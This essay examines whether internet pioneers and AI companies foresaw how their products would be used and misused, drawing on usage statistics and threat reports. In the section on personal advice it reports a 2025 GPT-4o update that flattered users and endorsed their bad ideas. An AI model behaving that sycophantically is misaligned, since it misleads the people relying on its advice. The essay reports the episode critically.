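- Anyone with the right telephone number could dial in through a TIP, a device that connected terminals directly to the network, and the TIP did not ask who was calling.
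- Some people enjoyed breaking into other people's systems.

He reported that at least two major computers had recently crashed in suspicious circumstances, and that two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password to a third. He suspected there were more break-ins than anyone knew about. Much of the network's growth also came from the TIPs, which let sites without their own computer take part.

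Junk mail was already a minor nuisance. The day after Metcalfe's memo, a staff member at the Stanford Research Institute circulated *Getting More Mail But Enjoying It Less?* (1973), with a printout of who belonged to which mailing list. He had found himself in groups he had never heard of. In July 1974 Thomas, who wrote Creeper, raised a more serious problem in RFC 644. He asked how a recipient could be sure that a message came from the named sender, and proposed a way to check.

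Jon Postel, who edited the RFCs, wrote *On the Junk Mail Problem* (RFC 706) in November 1975. He was mainly worried that a malfunctioning computer would flood another with messages, which the second machine would have to read in order to reject. This is now called a denial-of-service attack, and Postel used nearly the same words. He suggested letting a computer tell the network to refuse everything from a particular source, including sources that were "simply annoying". People sometimes cite the paper as a prediction of spam, which gives it slightly too much credit.

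Advertising on the ARPANET began on 3 May 1978, when a marketing manager at Digital, Ken Olsen's company, sent several hundred users an invitation to see its new computers. The network's managers reprimanded the company, and hardly anyone did the same for years. Baran had predicted advertising by electronic mail in 1971, but he expected it to be a service that advertisers would pay for. On the internet the sender paid almost nothing, so it was worth writing to a million people even if only one became a customer.

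### Why the builders left security weak

The builders expected to know everybody on the network. ARPA's contractors and their staff could lose access if they misbehaved, as Digital's reprimand suggested. David Clark, who led the design of the internet's rules in the 1980s, told the Washington Post in 2015 that he and his colleagues had known there were untrustworthy people, but "we thought we could exclude them".

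The internet's designers also had priorities other than security. In a 1988 paper, Clark listed the internet's design goals in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed, and the last was to account for who used what. The list did not include protection against intruders. At an early meeting, the IETF, the group of engineers who develop the internet's standards, sorted its concerns by urgency and put access control and authentication among those for the next one to three years.

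According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), the decision not to require security dates from the start of the ARPANET. Willis Ware, the RAND engineer who had warned about privacy, also warned that a network would make secrets easier to steal. Lukasik took the warning to the ARPANET team, who begged him not to impose a security requirement. They compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry passengers. Kaplan was writing nearly fifty years later, so the wording may have changed in retelling, but Ware gave his warning in a 1967 paper.

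Some of the remedies were hard to use. Encryption was slow on the computers of the 1970s. Vint Cerf, who designed the internet's basic rules with Kahn, has said that he worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency but could not share its classified methods with his colleagues. But users could easily have chosen better passwords, and a TIP could have required callers to identify themselves.

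In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the internet and slowed or stopped thousands of computers. Estimates of about 6,000, or a tenth of all those connected, were largely guesswork. One way the program got in was by guessing passwords, including the user's name spelled backwards, almost exactly as Metcalfe had described fifteen years earlier. By about 2009 more than four fifths of all email was spam, which made spam the main use of email by number of messages sent.

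### Unforeseen and unaddressed harms

A harm is unforeseen if no developer described it before it became common. It is unaddressed if developers described it while they could still have reduced it, but did little. People often call unaddressed harms unforeseen. The difference matters because better forecasting can help only with unforeseen harms. Reducing an unaddressed harm requires someone with the authority and motive to act on a forecast that already exists.

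| Harm | Developers' early statement | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins with guessed passwords | Metcalfe, 1973 | Left it to each site |
| Mail with a forged sender | Thomas, 1974 | Adopted no general check |
| Floods of unwanted messages | Postel, 1975 | Relied mostly on good behaviour |
| Mass advertising by mail | Baran, 1971, as a business | Reprimanded the sender in 1978 |
| Illegal copying on the web | Berners-Lee, 1989 | Set it aside as secondary |

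The last row comes from the CERN proposal, in which Berners-Lee noted that writing about hypertext sometimes discussed copyright enforcement and data security. He said both were of secondary importance at CERN, where exchanging information mattered more than secrecy. He was right about CERN, but when the web spread beyond it, his judgement about one laboratory's needs became the default for everyone.

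Mass advertising fits neither definition neatly, because Baran foresaw it but not its harm. Online tracking is a poor fit for a similar reason. Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER would have recorded what its owner read and bought, much as advertising networks now do, but they imagined it serving that owner. They did say that users should control who could see their files, and that security and privacy were "beginning to get the attention they deserve".

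Other harms seem to have been unforeseen, at least in these documents. None of the early memos describes criminals hijacking millions of home computers to send spam, a common practice since the early 2000s. To predict it, an engineer in 1975 would have had to expect ordinary homes to have cheap computers that were always connected and that nobody looked after.

The builders have a fair defence for not imposing strict controls in the first few years. In 1973 the ARPANET linked 45 computers, and such controls might have ended the informal cooperation that made it useful. The defence is weaker for 1982, when, eight years after Thomas's memo, they published a new standard for transferring mail between computers that still let a sender claim to be anyone. Feinler and Vittal date the first attempt to authenticate internet mail senders to June 2004.

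## What AI companies expected their first products to be used for

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. He wrote it to study communication between people and machines. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words by simple rules. It might answer "I am very unhappy these days" with "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question and does not need to know much about the world.

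Weizenbaum did not expect people to confide in ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few sentences with it. Kenneth Colby and two other psychiatric researchers suggested in 1966 that one computer could handle several hundred patients an hour, which appalled Weizenbaum. He had not forecast how ELIZA would be used and sold nothing, so there is no prediction to evaluate. But his book showed, decades before a company sold a chatbot, that people would tell a program their troubles.

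### GPT-3 and its customers

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a research laboratory. In May 2020 it described GPT-3, a language model, which is software that has learned how to continue a passage of text by training on a vast collection of writing. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company first viewed GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and so filtered offensive text out of its training data less thoroughly than it might have.

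OpenAI had nevertheless published two short lists of uses. When it announced GPT-2, the previous model, in February 2019, it expected such systems to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, listed code and prose completion, help with grammar, stories for games, better search results and answers to questions. This list was good, though it took up only one sentence of the 75-page paper, just before a discussion of possible harms.

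In June 2020 OpenAI opened an application programming interface (API) that let other companies send text to GPT-3 and build the replies into their own products. It offered the interface for "virtually any English language task", a description that did not rank the likely uses. OpenAI said it needed revenue to pay for research, and it left most of the choice of uses to its customers. By March 2021 it counted more than 300 applications, including a text adventure game and a tool that summarised feedback from shoppers.

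Ouyang and colleagues (2022) provide the best early measurement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They sorted a sample of the requests that customers had typed:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Answering open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Everything else | 22.4% |

The requests came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out the models, so requests from finished products may have had a different mix of uses. Writing was by far the most common use in the Playground requests, though, and OpenAI had named it in both lists.

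OpenAI was less prepared for its customers' overwhelming preference for the InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow instructions as part of its long-term safety research, with no commercial motive at first. The company also learned from customers about uses that had previously been impractical, such as drawing conclusions from thousands of written comments, and about some misuses it had not expected.

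### A bet on ChatGPT's first week

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the team called it a "low-key research preview" and the company worried that it would be a dud, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, explained the low expectations: "It couldn't even do arithmetic."

Some OpenAI employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, so even the highest guess was too low by a factor of at least ten. The guesses are useful evidence because the employees made them in private and weren't trying to impress investors. However, the story comes from one unnamed employee, who told it about a year later.

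Nick Turley, who leads the ChatGPT product, said in interviews in 2025 that OpenAI had planned to collect data over the holidays and then wind the service down. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that much the same models had been available through the API for almost a year. To people who had already used those models, ChatGPT must have looked like old technology with a new interface. They underestimated how useful a free web page would be to people who had never written a program.

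The pool was a forecast of how many people would adopt the product, like IBM's hope of five orders for the 701, which was off by a factor of less than four. The pool doesn't show what the employees expected the million users to type.

### What OpenAI said ChatGPT was for

OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT did not forecast how people would use it. OpenAI wrote that it was introducing ChatGPT to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. In the sample conversations, one user asks for help with faulty code, another asks about a theorem, and a third wants a short note to introduce himself to a neighbour. These examples cover programming, information and writing, but they are weak evidence of the uses OpenAI expected because they were chosen to show what ChatGPT could do.

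Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific on Twitter the same day. He wrote that people would soon have assistants that "talk to you, answer questions, and give advice". Later they would have something that carried out tasks for them, and eventually something that discovered new knowledge. He called ChatGPT an early demonstration of this.

Altman listed the uses in the order he expected them to arrive, not by importance, and "soon" doesn't set a clear deadline. But he wrote the post, which has a date on it, before the public had used the product, and he put answers and advice first. It was a much better forecast than the staff's guess about numbers.

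### What people did with ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues (2025), a group of economists mostly at OpenAI, published the first large study of the question in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They drew about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and had language models sort a message from each by topic and purpose, so that no researcher read what users had written. They checked the automatic labels against people's judgments on a separate, public set of conversations. The sample left out business accounts, users under 18 and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the announcement of the study, gives 1.5 million conversations, probably because the economists used more than one sample.)

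Nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages fell into three groups: practical guidance, writing and seeking information. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a newsletter article about the study, puts their shares at 28.3%, 28.1% and 21.3%. Practical guidance covers how-to advice, ideas and teaching, and ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that tutoring alone made up about a tenth of all messages. Programming made up only 4.2%, but by mid-2025 people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so more than 100 million a day were about programming.

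The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. The number of work messages more than tripled over the same period, but personal messages grew about eightfold. At work, users mostly asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text they already had, and less often to write something new.

OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly, and the latest cover messages up to September 2026. Practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1%, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that requests for information make up about one in five, roughly level with writing. Work-related requests have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*), and Americans who use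 ChatGPT for work most often want help with decisions.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 study. The newer series shows work use declining over the whole period, even though its figure for September 2026 (32.2%) is higher than the 2025 study's figure for mid-2025 (27%). OpenAI has also revised its data, and Southern points out that the rise in information-seeking now looks smaller than in an earlier release. The order of the leading uses is more reliable than comparisons of percentages between releases.

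What people use ChatGPT for is still changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making and analysing pictures and other media was the fastest-growing use in summer 2026, at 7.8% of messages, after the company released a new image generator in April. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people who stayed with ChatGPT for six months doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. That figure leaves out anyone who signed up and then sent nothing for four weeks, so it describes people who liked the product. But it suggests that many users discover what ChatGPT is useful for after they start using it, as OpenAI did after releasing it.

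In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI. By 2026 the company had a new advertising business, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggested that the shift from work to personal use could help it.

### Programming by other measures

OpenAI's consumer data can't establish how important programming is to AI companies. *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its sample excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool, and so probably underrepresents business and technical use. Professional programmers who move from ChatGPT to Codex are no longer counted.

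When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it suggested using it for summarising, search, creative and collaborative writing, answering questions and coding. By February 2026 coding was the largest use of the Claude website, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. This was despite programmers moving to Claude Code, a separate tool, and using the models through the API. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also described this move towards more automated work, and found that the website's other uses were becoming more varied.

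Anthropic's later *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives a different impression, mainly because it classifies conversations by what people took away from them. Code and other technical products accounted for only about a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, a tool for office tasks. When a programmer asks why a program fails and gets a paragraph in reply, the conversation counts as an explanation, but it would count as coding if the report classified conversations by task.

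| What the company counted | Leading use | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer messages by topic, September 2026 | Practical advice, 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude website by task, February 2026 | Programming, 35% | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork by output, spring 2026 | Explanations, 17% | About a sixth |

Programming very probably accounts for a larger share of Anthropic's computing than of its conversations, though the company's report doesn't give a total. Anthropic measured computing use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. In a batch of ten app-building conversations and ninety explanations, the app-building ones would use more than 60% of the tokens. These figures leave out Claude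 Code, where 54% of sessions ran on Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable and expensive types of model, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

Revenue figures also suggest that programming is a major use of Claude. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year. Anthropic gave that figure in February 2026, when it put its total revenue at $14 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in about 18%. Programming's share is at least that large, because many programmers pay for Claude through the API or through other companies' tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes the company's growth in 2026 to demand from businesses for Claude's coding abilities. Business users who don't write code spend on average less than $75 a month, according to Anthropic's share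 prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

Programming is probably the main use of Anthropic's products by revenue, but none of these sources gives its full share of that revenue. It is clearly not the main use of ChatGPT by number of messages.

### Claude Code and the rest of the office

Claude Code is a recent example of a tool that people used for work its developer hadn't planned for. It runs on a programmer's computer, where it can read files and write and test code. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, began it as a side project in 2024, and his colleagues adopted it before the company released a public preview in February 2025.

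When Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, it wrote that programmers had used Claude Code for coding, as it had expected, and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else". Cherny's examples included planning holidays, making slides, recovering wedding photographs from a hard drive and controlling an oven. A program that can open files and run commands can reorganise a folder of invoices as easily as a folder of code. But Claude Code ran in a terminal, a window where the user types commands, and most office workers never open one.

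Anthropic built Cowork to do the same kind of work as Claude Code without showing the code. According to the prospectus, people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. People also used Claude Code to write blog posts. The median session that produced one contained a single request, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation that did.

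The story is good publicity because it makes customers look inventive and the product look versatile, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence of a failed forecast. Anthropic said that Claude Code was for programming, and programming is almost certainly still what most people do with it. Even the prospectus's showcase, in which NASA engineers used it to plan a drive for a Mars rover, involved writing commands for a machine. Anthropic did not foresee a set of smaller uses, and it had a product for them within a year.

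### Personal advice and companionship

Whether AI companies foresaw that people would treat a chatbot as a friend or a counsellor depends on the company, and on keeping advice separate from companionship. Someone who asks how to word an apology to a sister wants advice, while someone who tells the chatbot about the quarrel every evening because nobody else is listening may want company. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she talked to his 1960s chatbot ELIZA, should have been enough of a hint that people would use chatbots this way.

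OpenAI gave its fullest account in May 2025, after a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version, released in late April, flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the numerical tests looked good and the company released it. OpenAI also said that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

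OpenAI's account of its priorities is believable, but it leaves out some of what the company had foreseen. Altman named advice as a use on the day ChatGPT launched. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o's talking voice in May 2024, he posted one word, "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. That August, in a section on emotional reliance in its GPT-4o safety document, OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less. The company knew about this use but gave it too little weight when it tested the April 2025 update.

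Character.AI expected from the start that people would use its product for companionship. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google, which was reluctant to release it, and they left in 2021 to found the company. Their service opened in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and let users talk to invented characters or create their own. Shazeer said in 2023 that an AI doctor would be slow to launch because it must not give false information, whereas an AI friend could be launched quickly because it was only entertainment and could make things up. He also said it would be "super, super helpful" to people who were lonely or depressed.

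These two statements are hard to reconcile, because what the friend makes up matters if lonely and depressed people rely on the product. The BBC reported in January 2024 that a character called Psychologist, which a psychology student in New Zealand had made for his own use, had received 78 million messages in little more than a year. The company replied that its users were more interested in entertainment, although Shazeer had forecast both uses. The company had a point, because a character from a computer game had received 282 million messages.

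Character.AI correctly predicted how people would use its product but misjudged how safe that use would be. Parents sued over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service, and in late 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Futurism reported the company's bankruptcy in October 2026.

Estimates of how often people use chatbots for companionship vary widely with the method. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%. Anthropic found in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations were for emotional support or similar purposes, and that companionship and role-play made up less than 0.5%. But in April 2025, Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship at the top of his list of uses in the Harvard Business Review. He ranked uses from posts on online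 forums, where people are more likely to describe getting help through a divorce than getting help shortening an email.

Surveys of people give far higher numbers than counts of messages. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. This is compatible with the message data, because if a third of users each devote one message in twenty to companionship and everyone else devotes none, companionship makes up less than 2% of messages. The OpenAI study also left out users under 18, and neither it nor Anthropic's study covered services such as Character.AI, which said that its active users spent about two hours a day on the service in 2023.

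In Gallup's survey, the young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may make them lonelier, and one survey can't separate the two. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had someone other than a chatbot to talk to.

Advice is a leading use by either measure. Companionship makes up a small share of messages, but many people use chatbots for it. People use Claude more for work than they do ChatGPT, but even on Claude, conversations shift at weekends from business letters and slides towards emotional support, medical questions and investments. Requests for advice on sleep peak at about five in the morning.

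### Scoring the AI companies

In the table below, the main use of GPT-3 is writing text, measured by share of requests in the Playground sample. ChatGPT's is practical advice, measured by consumer messages in September 2026, and Claude's is programming, measured by conversations on the website in February 2026. The main use of Claude Code is programming, and that of Character.AI is talking to invented characters. Both are judged by time spent and are fairly obvious without a published breakdown.

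| Developer and date | Named | Ranked first | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, ELIZA, 1966 | No forecast | No forecast | No product |
| OpenAI, GPT-3, 2019–20 | Yes | No result | Partly |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT announcement, 2022 | No forecast | No forecast | Partly |
| Altman, ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic, Claude, 2023 | Yes | No result | Partly |
| Anthropic, Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
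| Character.AI, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many entries in the last column are "partly" because OpenAI and Anthropic sold general tools. They trained ChatGPT and the first Claude to answer whatever people asked, which suits advice and programming but would have suited many other uses too. Altman's "partly" for ranking is generous, since he gave the order in which he expected uses to arrive, not how common each would be.

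The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look because each company chose a use first and then built a product that did little else, at least in the form most people saw. Anthropic designed Claude Code for programmers, and Character.AI designed its service for people who wanted to talk to characters. Both companies were more like the designer of a single-purpose device than like Edison, who listed a dozen uses for the phonograph. Most of their uncertainty was about how many customers they would have and what would happen to those customers.

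Altman's post deserves the same suspicion as Bell's letter to his father, because Altman often posts about the future. Nobody seems to have counted how often OpenAI's leaders listed advice first when they wrote about uses of language models in 2022. The posts are public, and counting would probably take a few hours.

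## Which misuses of AI products their developers foresaw

OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 covers the model's benefits in one sentence and its possible misuses in about a page. OpenAI staff had by then been publishing forecasts of misuse for two years, starting before the company had a language model to sell.

### Three early lists

The first forecast came out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered attacks that used existing technology or technology they thought plausible within five years. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They sorted the threats into three groups:

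- Digital attacks included automated hacking, imitated voices and fraudulent messages tailored to each victim.
- Physical attacks included swarms of armed drones and driverless cars that someone had tricked into crashing.
- Political attacks included mass surveillance of dissidents, fake videos of national leaders and propaganda written for individual voters.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* illustrated some possible misuses with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot containing a bomb follows a ministry's own robots into the building and kills the finance minister. The paper said its scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and that people would undoubtedly invent misuses nobody had thought of.

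OpenAI published its next list of misuses in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model and released one about a twelfth of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

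*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the next day that the reaction among language researchers was largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In August it had said that misuse of the version already released might change its plan for the full model, but it found almost none. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how the company monitored online forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. Some of these people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. The researchers admitted that they could not see what governments and sophisticated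 criminals were doing. They also predicted that somebody would eventually offer the public an easy way to generate text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse the technology. OpenAI began offering such a service to selected customers seven months after it released the full model.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, lists misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and pretexting (inventing a story to get information out of somebody) as potential misuses. OpenAI judged that the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors was "not immediate", because it had found no successful misuse since GPT-2 and the models were still unreliable. For example, if a propaganda bot writes a thousand posts a day and 1% are gibberish, someone has to read all thousand to find the ten bad ones. OpenAI suspected that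 later models would be reliable enough to interest criminals more.

OpenAI's researchers did not think their lists were complete. In October 2020 they met academics to discuss GPT-3, and one topic was the difficulty of working out all the possible uses and misuses, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021).

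### What OpenAI found by 2022

In March 2022, after almost two years of selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI reported that it had designed its rules and detection mainly for misleading political content, and for malware written with Codex, its model for computer code. It had since stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. These included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in its risk assessments.

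OpenAI included spam in its 2019 and 2020 lists of misuses but underrated it, and did not list racist role-play in either year. The closest entry was abusive posts on social media, which have a target, whereas someone acting out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may never show it to anyone. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the cases, so nobody outside the company can tell how far off its ranking was.

OpenAI also limited the length of text that customers could generate with GPT-3. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and the company feared that GPT-3 would automate this. After a pilot study of longer texts, it concluded that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater risk.

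The length limit was probably misdirected from the start, because an advertisement for a miracle cure takes only two sentences and a propagandist who wants a long article can ask for it in parts. But the pilot is weak evidence about determined propagandists, because OpenAI ran such pilots with a small number of customers it had agreed to work with.

### The 2023 study of influence operations

OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory spent more than a year studying how propagandists might use language models, the misuse that worried OpenAI most. They held a workshop for 30 experts in October 2021 and published the results in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) were highly confident that propagandists would find the models useful, but said exactly how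 they would use them was unclear. They also listed possible changes to influence operations, which can now be compared with the cases that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026.

| Possible change, 2023 | Evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Unclear |
| Propaganda firms for hire become more important | Some support |
| Campaigns grow | More text, but often no larger audience |
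| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | Yes, though the chatbot was in a scam |
| Messages become more persuasive | Little evidence |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Detected cases can't settle this |

The prediction about firms for hire was fairly accurate. In March 2025 Anthropic described a professional service that ran influence campaigns for clients. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when each fake account should comment, like or share. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. A private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran one of them. Two cases are enough to show that such firms use AI, but not that the firms have become more important.

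Goldstein and colleagues were right that writing would become cheap, but cheap text did not reliably bring propagandists an audience. The two Chinese campaigns mostly produced short comments, and hardly anyone responded. OpenAI put both campaigns in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some posts from a Russian network got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The main difference was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

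Long articles have done better than OpenAI expected in 2022. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a user, probably Chinese, who generated short comments about a dissident and long anti-American articles in Spanish. The comments attracted little attention, but news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian and an Iranian operation. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the campaigns that placed false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The Iranians had placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

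OpenAI later changed its mind about long articles, but its original fear of them was partly right. The articles succeeded because newspapers already have readers. Money may also have helped, since one of the Latin American articles was labeled "sponsored".

According to *Bot Mutiny*, the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, a use that none of the forecasts mentioned. In most cases, it adds, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published seemed to be those employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yet the campaign was successful, and OpenAI placed it in Category 5, the highest category it had ever given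 to an operation it disrupted.

### What company threat reports can show

A published case is good evidence that a misuse happens, so it is enough for the naming test, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the misuse is.

Companies can count only the abuse they detect on their own products. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it could see only a small portion of the activity in one scheme, in which fake applicants used ChatGPT to get and then do remote jobs. A careful propagandist may also run a model on his own computer, where no company can monitor its use. The Chinese official whose account OpenAI banned before its February 2026 report described a programme with hundreds of staff that ran models this way.

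Companies also choose what to investigate and what to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin, but OpenAI may look harder for misuse from China, so the report doesn't show that 40% of misuse comes from there. The choice can also suit the company. OpenAI's June 2026 report was about foreign campaigns against data centres and OpenAI itself, though it said that the campaigns had exploited existing public concerns and found no sign that they had changed anyone's mind.

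The harm is even harder to measure. Investigators often rely on what the culprits typed, and culprits who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. Cases may rise from one year to the next only because the company hired more investigators.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Brundage and colleagues had named versions of these five in 2018, but their scenarios did not include biological misuse, another of Anthropic's areas. The seven areas do not include cheating at school, sexual images or harm to vulnerable users. A team that looks for spies and criminals would not normally handle those, so threat reports can leave out misuses that affect far more people.

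### Fraud

Developers predicted fraud well. It was in all three early lists, and Brundage and colleagues foresaw that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language and that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations.

Both happened in a scam that OpenAI described in February 2026. Criminals, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men who were interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted, then passed him to human operators on Telegram. The operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages asking for larger and larger payments. The scammers called the last payment the "kill". They may have been defrauding hundreds of people a month, but OpenAI could not verify this.

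A second group, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who recovered money for people who had already been cheated. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation. The dating scammers also had it analyse their accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. One user, who gave his occupation as "scammer", asked for tax advice. The early lists covered fraudulent messages more than the administration behind them, though Brundage and colleagues did expect criminals to automate chores such as processing payments.

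### Cheating in education

OpenAI named cheating on essays as a misuse two and a half years before it released ChatGPT, but in only three words, "fraudulent academic essay". Solaiman and colleagues had hinted at it in 2019, when they listed education as a field where people might need to detect machine-written text. The 2022 review doesn't mention students.

OpenAI does not seem to have prepared much for students submitting ChatGPT's writing as their own. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch. That month OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text, which caught 26% of such text in the company's own tests. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July. Its 2019 detector had recognised GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy, so the company may have expected detection to stay easier than it did.

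Cheating is also hard to count. A request for an 800-word essay on *Macbeth* may come from a student who will hand it in, a student who wants an example, or a teacher preparing a lesson. OpenAI's usage studies would put all three under writing or tutoring.

### Sexual images made without consent

In late 2017 people began using face-swapping programs to put real people into pornographic videos, and posted many of the videos on Reddit. This was already happening when Brundage and colleagues wrote about it, in one paragraph, as an early sign that the public would no longer be able to trust video. They did not discuss how it affected the people in the videos. OpenAI's 2019 announcement also mentioned deepfakes only as a reason to be sceptical of what one sees.

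Developers therefore knew of this misuse more than four years before the first widely used image generators came out in 2022, and some developers planned for misuse of those generators. Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, at first let people use it only through a hosted service. But someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and anyone with a suitable computer could then run it without the company's filters.

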